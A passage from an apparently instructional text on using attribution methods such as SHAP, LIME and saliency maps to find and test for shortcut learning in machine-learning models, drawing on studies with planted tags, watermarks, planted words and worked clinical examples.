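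The tree's top feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of the attack traffic on the training network but in only 0.42% and 0.09% on two other networks. When Hakim and colleagues ran the models on those networks without retraining, F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on one and between 0.09 and 0.13 on the other. The port categories are a likely cause, but other differences may also have contributed, since the networks had different devices and one dataset lacked four of the features.

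In the pneumonia model, the scanner type passes the timing check because it is known before the prediction. But staff choose the scanner based on how ill the patient is, so the link between scanner type and pneumonia may not hold at a hospital that chooses scanners differently.

### Reading a plot of values against scores

To see in which direction a feature pushes the output, which a ranking doesn't show, designers use a SHAP dependence plot. It has a dot for every case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Mindful Modeler's *Use interpretability to improve and debug your ML model*, an article in a newsletter about machine learning, suggests comparing the plot with what experts know. If they know that a feature lowers the outcome but the plot slopes upwards, somebody may have coded the feature with the wrong sign.

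The shape of a feature's plot can be informative too. In the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues, the plot for systolic blood pressure turned upwards between 120 and 140 mmHg, which matches what doctors already knew about the risk. At 180 mmHg, the scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 on the model's log-hazard scale. A vertical spread like this appears when a feature's effect depends on other features. Colouring the dots by age showed that age accounted for most of the spread, because high blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk more in younger people.

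By contrast, a model that used the patient number in the breast cancer competition described earlier would probably produce a plot that changes in abrupt steps, with high scores for numbers below 20,000 and low scores for those between 100,000 and 500,000. There is no obvious medical reason for risk to change suddenly at an administrative number.

Lundberg and colleagues also draw a summary plot, which gives each feature a row of dots. Each dot represents one person and is positioned by that person's SHAP value for the feature. Blood protein had a low average importance in the mortality model, but its row had a long tail of people whose high protein levels greatly raised their predicted risk.

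A feature can be spurious even if its plot looks plausible. In the pneumonia model, the scanner's plot would have dots at only two heights, −0.40 for fixed scanners and 0.40 for portable ones. A doctor would expect portable scanners to have the higher score. The only odd thing is that the dots for each type have no vertical spread, which means the scanner has the same effect however the lungs look.

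### Explaining errors and confident successes

Designers can start with the model's errors, which often happen when the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Suppose a healthy patient with clear lungs has had a portable scan. The pneumonia model outputs 0.9, and SHAP gives the scanner a score of 0.40 and opacity a score of 0, so the whole false alarm comes from the scanner.

Designers need to examine correct predictions as well as errors, because a shortcut gives the right answer whenever the usual association holds. In the training data, 90% of the patients with clear lungs and a portable scan do have pneumonia. The model confidently diagnoses them correctly because their scans are portable, which is also why it misdiagnoses the other 10%. A confident diagnosis of pneumonia from a scan without any opacity therefore deserves as much attention as a mistake.

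In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a well-known shortcut by examining correct predictions. They compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well, so the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through a model, to map which parts of the image mattered to each. The horse and rider mattered most to the neural network, while the lower left corner mattered most to an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. In about a fifth of the horse pictures, that corner contained a tag naming the source of the photograph.

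Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the suspicion by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" output but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The next section covers a 2026 re-examination of the watermark finding.

Vela and Pellicer found a different fault by explaining their system's errors. They ran the system on ordinary traffic from their own computer, and it classified all 111 events as attacks. SHAP helped them trace part of the problem to a feature that counted events in the previous 60 seconds without allowing for the length of the recording. The recording lasted only 16 seconds, and the model treated a brief burst of activity like a sustained attack. A later version classified about 87% of the events as normal, but they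 had also changed the attack categories and training labels by then, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the event count alone.

### Do explanations help people notice a shortcut?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad model. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features computed by an existing neural network. On 60 other photographs, the model predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

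The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted the image patches behind each prediction, and answered again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

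| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment was an easy case. Snow determined nearly every prediction, people can see and name it, and the ten pictures included two mistakes that pointed to it. Twelve students had worked it out without help. No group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The students also never judged a good model, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones or just make them more suspicious. Ribeiro and colleagues did ask people to choose between a better and a worse model in their experiments with newsgroup texts.

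They also simulated users, which allowed many more trials. They took book and DVD reviews labelled as positive or negative and added ten artificial features. Each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data, where it no longer helped predict the label. They then trained pairs of random forests (ensembles of decision trees) until the two forests' validation accuracy was within 0.1% but their test accuracy differed by at least 5%. Validation accuracy therefore could not show which forest was better.

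A simulated user saw explanations for a limited number of reviews and marked any artificial feature that appeared in them as untrustworthy. The user then counted the predictions that depended on the marked features and chose the forest with fewer of them. Across 800 runs, users with LIME picked the better forest more often than users with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one. Choosing the reviews with SP-LIME rather than at random helped most when the user saw only a few reviews.

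This is stronger evidence than the husky experiment that LIME reveals weak spurious features, because each planted feature only weakly predicted the label. But the simulated user immediately recognised every artificial feature. A real designer would have to notice that an ordinary word in the explanation doesn't belong there.

### Comparing sites, periods and subgroups

If a model does much worse at another hospital, a designer has reason to search for shortcuts, and attributions can suggest where to look. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Like earlier studies, they took positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive images came mostly from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from the US National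 Institutes of Health. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps, which highlight the regions that contribute most to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left and right markers and the edges of the image. The markers differed in style between the sources, and the edges reflected how patients had been positioned. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

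Good results at a second site would not have ruled out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning partly carried over between their datasets, so a network could use positioning and still do well on images from another dataset. Drawing both classes from one region did not solve the problem either. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which all came from the area around Valencia, also did well on their own test split and badly on other datasets.

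Designers can compare periods in the same way. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency department admissions during the COVID-19 pandemic, suggests averaging SHAP values over fixed periods to track each feature's importance. The Mindful Modeler article gives an example from a competition to forecast water flow at 26 sites in the western United States. Forecasts should improve as the season goes on, but the author's model became much worse at the last forecast date. The author calculated permutation importance for that date alone and found that every weather feature scored zero, because a mistake in preparing the data had left those features empty for that date.

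Such comparisons need some care because SHAP values depend on the background data. A second hospital uses portable scanners for 90% of its patients. With all its patients as the background, the scanner's aggregate SHAP value in the pneumonia model is only 0.144 (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.72), compared with 0.40 at the first hospital. A designer might wrongly conclude that the model relies less on the scanner at the second hospital.

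When the first hospital's patients are the background for both hospitals, the aggregate value is 0.40 at each. The signed average, which keeps the plus and minus signs, is 0 at the first hospital and 0.32 at the second (0.9 × 0.40 − 0.1 × 0.40), so the scanner raises the average prediction at the second hospital by 0.32. Designers who compare sites should therefore use the same background for every site and look at signed averages as well as absolute ones.

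### Attributing the loss instead of the output

SHAP can explain a model's loss, which measures how wrong each prediction is. A negative score then means that the feature reduced the error for that case, and a positive score means that the feature increased it.

Lundberg and colleagues used each feature's loss score to monitor a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They trained the model on the first year of a dataset of 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features, then ran it on the next three years as if it were in use. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the overall loss, because few procedures took place in those rooms. But the loss score for the room 6 feature clearly shifted from negative to positive when the labels were swapped.

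The same plots also revealed problems that nobody had introduced on purpose. Errors due to the general anaesthesia feature rose sharply soon after the first year, and the researchers traced this to a fault in one hospital's record system that had left the field blank. The feature for atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, reduced the error at first but increased it by the end, because new equipment and staffing had made the procedure faster.

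Designers can also use loss scores to learn why a feature helps. The time of day reduced the error most for procedures that began just after 7:30 and 8:30 a.m., when that hospital system scheduled long routine operations. The feature is useful there, but a hospital with a different schedule could not rely on it.

The pneumonia model shows what loss attribution can and can't detect. Take squared error as the loss, with pneumonia coded as 1 and no pneumonia as 0. If the prediction is right, the loss is 0.01 when the scanner is known and 0.41 on average when it is unknown, so the scanner's loss score is −0.40. If the prediction is wrong, the loss is 0.81 when the scanner is known, and the score is +0.40. The averages are:

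| Hospital | Correct predictions | Scanner's average loss score | Scanner's aggregate SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 90% | −0.32 | 0.40 |
| Hospital that assigns scanners without regard to illness | 50% | 0 | 0.40 |

(The second row assumes that half of the patients there have pneumonia and half have portable scans.) On the training data, the scanner looks like the most helpful feature. Its loss score reveals the problem only when the designer has labelled cases from a place where the scanner's association with pneumonia does not hold. Loss attribution is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand, though the designer still has to wait for the true labels.

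### Clustering many explanations

To catch a shortcut that affects only a few cases, designers can let an algorithm sort the explanations into groups and then look at a few from each group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed one such method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It makes a relevance map for every image in a class and groups similar maps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between the maps. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the maps fall into clearly separate groups. A person then looks at each group and decides what its members have in common.

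SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The classifier relied most on the horse and rider in one group, and on the wooden hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport in another. In the remaining two, it relied on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound on horses. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the borders of the pictures. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had previously inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut, which is good evidence that clustering can find things that manual inspection misses.

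Clustering also works for tabular data. Lundberg and colleagues grouped the people in their mortality data by their SHAP values rather than by the features themselves. Ages and cholesterol levels have different units, but SHAP values are all in the units of the model's output, so features that hardly affect the prediction hardly affect the grouping. People fall into the same group when the model gives them a similar risk for similar reasons. One group was young people with signs of inflammation, and another was underweight older people. If a model used a portable scanner as a shortcut for only 1% of patients, those patients could form a separate group.

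In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) start from a suspected attribute, such as the background in bird pictures. They compare the attribution maps of three models: the one under investigation, a second trained on data where the attribute is balanced, and a third trained to predict the attribute itself. After accounting for what the second model's map explains, they count regions where the first and third maps agree as evidence of a shortcut. They then group the images by where this evidence lies.

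Across five image datasets, they found several distinct patterns within a single dataset, with different error rates, which one average map would have merged. A designer could use the groups to decide which images to inspect first, but must name the attribute and have labels for it before the search begins. SpRAy doesn't require this, though a person must still look at a group of images and recognise what they share.

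## Can attributions reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Attributions can help confirm that an image model relies on a visible shortcut, but they are much worse at alerting a designer who doesn't already suspect one. In controlled experiments, attribution maps highlighted planted tags and watermarks even when the model did not rely on them, so the highlighting alone was not enough to identify the faulty models. There is less evidence about tabular data, where some of the problems with images don't arise.

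The success stories in the previous section aren't enough to answer this question, because they leave out the shortcuts that designers missed and the sound models that they wrongly suspected. Researchers measure both kinds of mistake by planting a shortcut. They add an artefact to the training images of one class, train a faulty model on those images and a sound model on ordinary ones, and compare the attributions.

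### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in three image tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, classifying knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on the images of children who had not reached puberty.

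To check whether a model relied on an artefact, the researchers added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images to the artefact's class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10% for each of the three artefacts. They then made attribution maps with four gradient methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network. They did not test SHAP or LIME.

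Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They used three measures:

- Known-signal detection compares the faulty model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the two models' maps of images without a tag. A high value is bad, because the faulty model's maps look normal.
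- False alarm compares the two models' maps of tagged images. A high value is bad, because the sound model looks faulty. A variant compares the sound model's map with the ideal tag-only map.

These are the results for the tag, with the range across the four methods:

| Task | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | Sound model's map compared with tag-only map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
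| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.51–0.68 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the faulty model relied on it, but the sound models' maps highlighted it too. For dog breeds, the sound model's plain-gradient map was closer to the tag-only map (0.76) than the faulty model's was (0.71). Guided backpropagation was best at detecting a known tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm values. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

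The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps show no sign of the shortcut when the tag is missing from the image. But for every method except guided backpropagation, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on their own scale, so the two models' maps did differ. They may have differed only because the two networks were trained separately. In any case, a designer usually has only one model, with no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

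### Would people reject the faulty model?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious signals.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw concept scores, which measure how much a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, affects the prediction, or the training images with the most influence on the prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

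| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad had some effect, since its users rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while the control group rated both the same. But their rating of 3 for the faulty model is the middle of the scale, and a team whose reviewers were undecided might well release the model. Among participants who were warned, only those with concept scores rejected the faulty model, and somebody has to name a concept before it can be scored.

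This seems to conflict with the husky experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues, in which nearly all the students noticed the snow after seeing LIME explanations. But the snow was easy to spot, and the experiments used different explanation methods. We can't tell from either result how often a designer using LIME would notice a less obvious shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues advise designers to use attributions to check for a specific suspected artefact. They recommend taking images that contain the artefact and explaining the model's output for the class associated with it.

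### A watermark scores highly whether or not it predicts the class

Clark and colleagues used the dog and cat experiment from the first section to investigate why attribution methods highlight watermarks. They trained one group of networks on confounded photographs, where most watermarks were on dogs, a second on balanced photographs, and a third on photographs without watermarks.

The confounded networks had learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. If attributions mainly reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should score much higher in the confounded networks.

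Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test image, one with a watermark and one without. They computed attribution maps with Integrated Gradients, deconvolution, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, and Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients. For each map, they divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. In all three groups of networks, this ratio was about 1 for images without a watermark and about 2 for images with one.

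The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced group explained only 2% or 3%. The ratio was consistently higher for the confounded networks, so the attributions contained some information about the shortcut, but the difference was too small to recognise by looking at a map.

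The watermark got its highest scores in networks that had never seen one during training. These scores may partly reflect how the networks behaved. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half of the images had a watermark, so the unfamiliar marks probably did affect their outputs. But a designer who took the high scores as a sign of a learned shortcut would be wrong.

Clark and colleagues argue that the methods respond mainly to visual salience, meaning bright or sharply outlined areas. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a model. The researchers also reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and new networks trained on them were about as accurate. But Gradient SHAP and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the watermark's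 area lower scores when the watermark was present. Deconvolution and the other variant still gave it higher scores.

A second experiment varied the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel a larger share of the score in brighter images, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to changes in brightness only when brightness had predicted the class. A designer would want this behavior, but deconvolution had failed the watermark test.

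These results weaken the evidence from a relevance map that highlights a source tag, as in the horse photographs of Lapuschkin and colleagues. Clark and colleagues even used the same settings for layer-wise relevance propagation. The evidence from editing photographs is unaffected, since adding a tag to a picture of a car changed the model's prediction to "horse".

### What the absolute scores hide

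Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score because they wanted to measure general importance rather than support for one class. This discards the sign, which could distinguish a shortcut from a nuisance. Suppose a watermark raises one model's "dog" output by 0.3 in every picture. In a second model, it raises the output by 0.3 in half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, depending on the part of the picture it covers. The mean absolute score is 0.3 in both models, but the mean signed score is 0.3 in the first and 0 in the second.

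The study's main comparison therefore doesn't show whether signed averages would have separated the confounded networks from the balanced ones. It also covers only one type of neural network, with each attribution method at its default settings. The study is strong evidence against judging models by unsigned heatmaps, as many designers do, but weaker evidence against attributions in general.

### Why a feature with no information about the label can score highly

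A suppressor, which helps a model only by cancelling noise in another feature, can cause a false alarm even when the SHAP values are exact. Wilming and colleagues derived this for the two-feature example from the first section, where x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η. The model computes x₁ − x₂, which always equals the label z. In the simplest version, the label z and the noise η are independent, and each is either −1 or 1.

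Both features average zero. For a linear model, interventional SHAP gives each feature its weight times its distance from the average, so x₁ scores x₁ and x₂ scores −x₂. The four possible cases are equally common:

| Label z | x₁ | x₂ | Model output | SHAP score of x₁ | SHAP score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

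In the second and third cases, the suppressor receives the whole score. The aggregate SHAP value is 1 for both features, so a designer would see them as equally important, although x₂ alone predicts the label no better than chance. LIME has the same problem, because its coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's weights, which here are 1 and −1.

Conditional SHAP reduces the suppressor's score but doesn't remove it. When x₁ is 2 or −2, x₁ alone determines the label, and x₂ scores 0. When x₁ is 0, the label is uncertain until x₂ is known, and the two features share the score equally. The aggregate values are then 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. Wilming and colleagues also found that, for normally distributed noise, both versions of SHAP generally give the suppressor a nonzero score if the noise in the two features is correlated.

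The scores describe the model correctly, since switching x₂ from 1 to −1 changes the output by 2. The mistake is to infer that x₂ predicts the label and is therefore a possible shortcut. A designer who removed x₂ for that reason and retrained the model would reduce accuracy from 100% to 75%, because with x₁ alone the model would have to guess in half of the cases. Similarly, Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a sensitive attribute such as sex only to remove that attribute's influence from other features.

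Signed scores can help here. Among cases with z = 1, the average SHAP score is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the pneumonia model that reads only the scanner, the scanner's average score is 0.32 among patients with pneumonia (0.9 × 0.40 − 0.1 × 0.40) and −0.32 among the others. So on average the scanner, unlike x₂, pushes the output toward the correct label. A designer can also check whether the feature is associated with the label. Wilming and colleagues showed that one such measure, the covariance between a feature and the model's output, is zero for the suppressor in their linear model. But these checks don't show whether an association will hold at another hospital, and they are less reliable when a feature's effect depends on other features.

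### Do these results apply to tables?

The suppressor problem applies fully, since the derivation concerns two ordinary columns. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also reports it in simulations, where SHAP, LIME and permutation importance were among the methods that could not identify suppressors as unimportant. According to the paper, the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields.

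Most tables have no equivalent of brightness, and the problem with reversed colour coding doesn't arise for a two-valued column with LIME or with SHAP using a data background. It does arise with Integrated Gradients, which gave the scanner a score of 0.80 for the pneumonia patient with a portable scan, using a baseline of zeros. If the column is recoded so that 0 means portable and 1 means fixed, the patient's scanner value equals the baseline and the score drops to 0, although the model gives every patient the same output as before. SHAP still gives 0.40 because it compares the patient with other patients, and LIME still gives 0.80 because it only uses whether a variant has the same type of scanner as the patient.

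Scores can also depend on how a column is coded. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) applied KernelSHAP and LIME to 120 people from a US census dataset with 12 features, and found that scores changed when numerical columns were divided into ranges. LIME's linear formula fitted the model about equally well throughout, so the change in scores couldn't be detected from the fit. The experiment had no planted shortcut, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

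The effect of an absent feature is also easier to see in a table. A patient without a portable scan still has a value in the scanner column, which SHAP scores at −0.40 in the pneumonia model, whereas a photograph without a watermark has no watermark to highlight. The cause-for-concern problem is therefore less serious for a table, as long as the background data includes both types of scanner.

Not every model would react to an unfamiliar feature as Clark and colleagues' networks did. If nobody in the training data had a portable scan, a decision tree could not split on the scanner column, and TreeSHAP would give that column a score of exactly zero.

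These are reasons to expect fewer false alarms with tables, but they don't replace an experiment. Studies such as the one by Hakim and colleagues on industrial networks show that a SHAP ranking can bring a suspicious column to a designer's attention, but not how often designers overlook a column with a plausible name. Adebayo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of data.

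### Planted words in text

Text allows a closer test of LIME, because researchers can plant a shortcut word and check where it appears in the ranking. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed a protocol for this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They added synthetic examples, in which special words determined the label, to datasets of film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In the others, the label depended on whether two words were both present, or on the order of two words.

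Bastings and colleagues first checked that the models had learned the shortcut. The models scored almost 100% on a test set in which only the special words predicted the label, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. The researchers then ranked the words of each text by attribution. They measured how many of the top words belonged to the shortcut and how far down the ranking a designer would need to read to find all the shortcut's words.

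They tested LIME, Integrated Gradients and two simpler gradient methods in many configurations. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT, a widely used language model. Details such as the choice of baseline, or whether to explain a probability or the raw score behind it, could make a large difference. In one film review, the name "eastwood" received the highest score from one gradient method and the lowest from LIME, so a designer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names would not know which method to trust.

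In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) made the planted words more realistic by using actors' names in film reviews. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. GPT-2, an older language model, learned the shortcut even though these names were in just 0.3% of the training reviews. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers inserted the "negative" actor's name.

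They then took 1,000 positive reviews and compared the score of the "negative" actor's name with that of a random name in the same place. Their method, which traces the output of selected parts of the network back to individual words, separated the two kinds of name well. LIME did about as well by AUC, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. However, LIME's scores for the two kinds of name were closer together, so a designer would find it harder to choose a cut-off in advance.

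This is encouraging for LIME, especially since Eshuijs and colleagues also used absolute scores. LIME could distinguish names that the model had linked to a label from names it had not, whereas the image methods in Clark and colleagues' study barely distinguished linked from unlinked watermarks. But Eshuijs and colleagues compared only the scores of names whose positions they already knew. A designer who suspected nothing would have to pick out the actor's name from the other words in the review.

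### Detecting a faulty model with the help of other models

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting that the three similarity measures don't distinguish a good explanation from a useless one. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known-signal detection and 0.996 for both cause for concern and false alarm. Ideal maps scored 1.000, 0.991 and 0.990 on the same measures. These scores are a good reason to distrust small differences between similarity values, but they don't affect the study with 200 people.

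Cardozo and colleagues proposed training a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a faulty model. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on computer-generated images of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 60. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

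With Integrated Gradients, the score was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one dataset and at least 0.98 on the other. On the second dataset, the classifier was almost always right, even for images that had no artefact and came from classes with no link to it. Those maps therefore contained information about the shortcut, although people could see no obvious sign of it.

A designer can't easily use that information. The classifier was trained on 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all relied on the same artefact. A designer who could build such a collection would already know which artefact to look for. The images were also far simpler than X-rays.

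*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that needs only two models besides the one under investigation: a balanced reference model and a predictor of the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. OSCAR came before the image-grouping method described in the previous section, which compares the same three models. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their typical attribution in each model. It then removes from the other two rankings whatever the reference model's ranking can explain and calculates how well they still agree.

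This comparison addresses the problem of salience because all three models receive the same test images. If a bright corner attracts attribution in every model, that attribution should largely cancel out. Averaging over many images can also reveal a difference too small to see in one map, such as the consistent difference Clark and colleagues found.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. In the most biased face and X-ray datasets, only 50 of the 10,000 training images broke the association between the label and the person's sex. The remaining correlation between the rankings was strong in all three domains, ranging from 0.76 to 0.97. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, it fell to around zero for chest X-rays and below zero for faces.

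OSCAR can work even when nobody knows what the shortcut looks like, which is useful because networks can often recognise a patient's sex from scans in ways doctors can't see. But it too needs labels for a suspected attribute. The images must also be roughly aligned, so that a region means the same thing in each one. If the real shortcut is a scanner setting that nobody recorded, an OSCAR test for sex might not find it.

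Steinmann and colleagues describe the same trade-off across detection methods. Some methods show people what a model relies on and leave them to judge whether that is spurious, while automatic methods need extra assumptions, for instance that a small group of examples lacks the spurious feature.

### Looking at the training images

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, point out that the cause of a mistake may be in the training images rather than the test image. They put a red square in the corner of training photographs of sheep but not in those of cows. The network learned to use the square to recognise sheep, so it often classified sheep without one as cows.

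They explained one of these mistakes with Grad-CAM, a common method for highlighting the regions of an image that contribute to a prediction. It mainly highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the cause of the mistake, a square that was missing from the image.

Bacha and George therefore searched for the training images that had most influenced the prediction. For each training image, they calculated how the network's weights would change to reduce its error on that image, and did the same for the test image. If the two changes point in similar directions, learning from the training image should also reduce the error on the test image. They then used gradients to find which pixels of the training image affected this similarity most.

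The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the highlighted pixels were mainly in the square. As the researchers put the square in a larger share of the sheep photographs, the network became worse at recognising sheep without it, and the square's pixels received higher scores.

In a separate check with small photographs of everyday objects and animals, the researchers trained a network for one more step on a partly masked training image. Keeping the 20% of pixels with the highest scores reduced the error on the test image, while keeping a random 20% increased it.

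Unlike OSCAR, this method doesn't require the designer to name an attribute. Someone still has to look at the influential images and realise that the red square doesn't belong, which is easy because it is bright but would be much harder for a slight blur. Bacha and George did not test how the method scores a conspicuous mark that the network has learned to ignore, so its rate of false alarms is unknown.

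## Does a near-zero score show that the model ignores a feature?

No, a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every example in a dataset even though the model's output on those examples depends on it. Designers prune features with low scores, and may lose some accuracy if the model depended on them. After repairing a model, designers may also take a low score as evidence that it no longer uses a suspect feature, and if they are wrong, the model still contains a shortcut.

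*ITU-DESC* (2026), which presents a risk score for dementia, gives a recent example of pruning. The researchers computed aggregate SHAP values in five folds of their data and removed every feature that scored zero in all five. They then compared the importance of each remaining feature with that of shuffled copies. They ran this comparison with ten random seeds and kept the features selected in at least eight of the ten runs. For tree models like theirs, a designer can also check the trees directly. If no tree splits on a feature, the feature can't affect the output.

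A nonzero score from exact interventional SHAP shows that the model uses the feature for some combination of inputs, but a zero doesn't show that the model never uses it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that a feature that never changes the output always scores zero under interventional SHAP but can score nonzero under conditional SHAP. In the pneumonia model, for example, opacity has an aggregate value of 0 under interventional SHAP but 0.12 under conditional SHAP, because knowing the opacity helps predict which scanner took the image.

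### A feature that scores zero at every data point

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a function can depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero. In their example, the function has two features and the data points all lie on a ring. The output depends on both features, but the SHAP value of the first is zero everywhere on the ring.

This is possible because interventional SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, so many of the combinations it tests fall in the ring's hole or in the corners outside it, where there are no data. The function's outputs there can cancel out the first feature's effect on the ring.

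A smaller example can be worked out by hand. Suppose half of the patients come from hospital A, which uses scanners 1 and 2 equally often, and half from hospital B, which has only scanner 3. A model gives these outputs:

| | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 | Scanner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 (never occurs) |
| Hospital B | 0.8 (never occurs) | 0.2 (never occurs) | 0.5 |

The model uses the scanner type, since patients at hospital A get an output of 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the scanner. The average output over all patients is 0.5. For a patient examined with scanner 1, learning the scanner first raises the expected output to 0.6, the average of 0.4 and 0.8. Learning the hospital first leaves the expected output at 0.5, and learning the scanner then lowers it to 0.4. The scanner's contributions, +0.1 and −0.1, average to zero, so its SHAP value for this patient is zero. For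 scanner 2 the signs are reversed, and for scanner 3 both contributions are zero, so the scanner's aggregate SHAP value is also zero.

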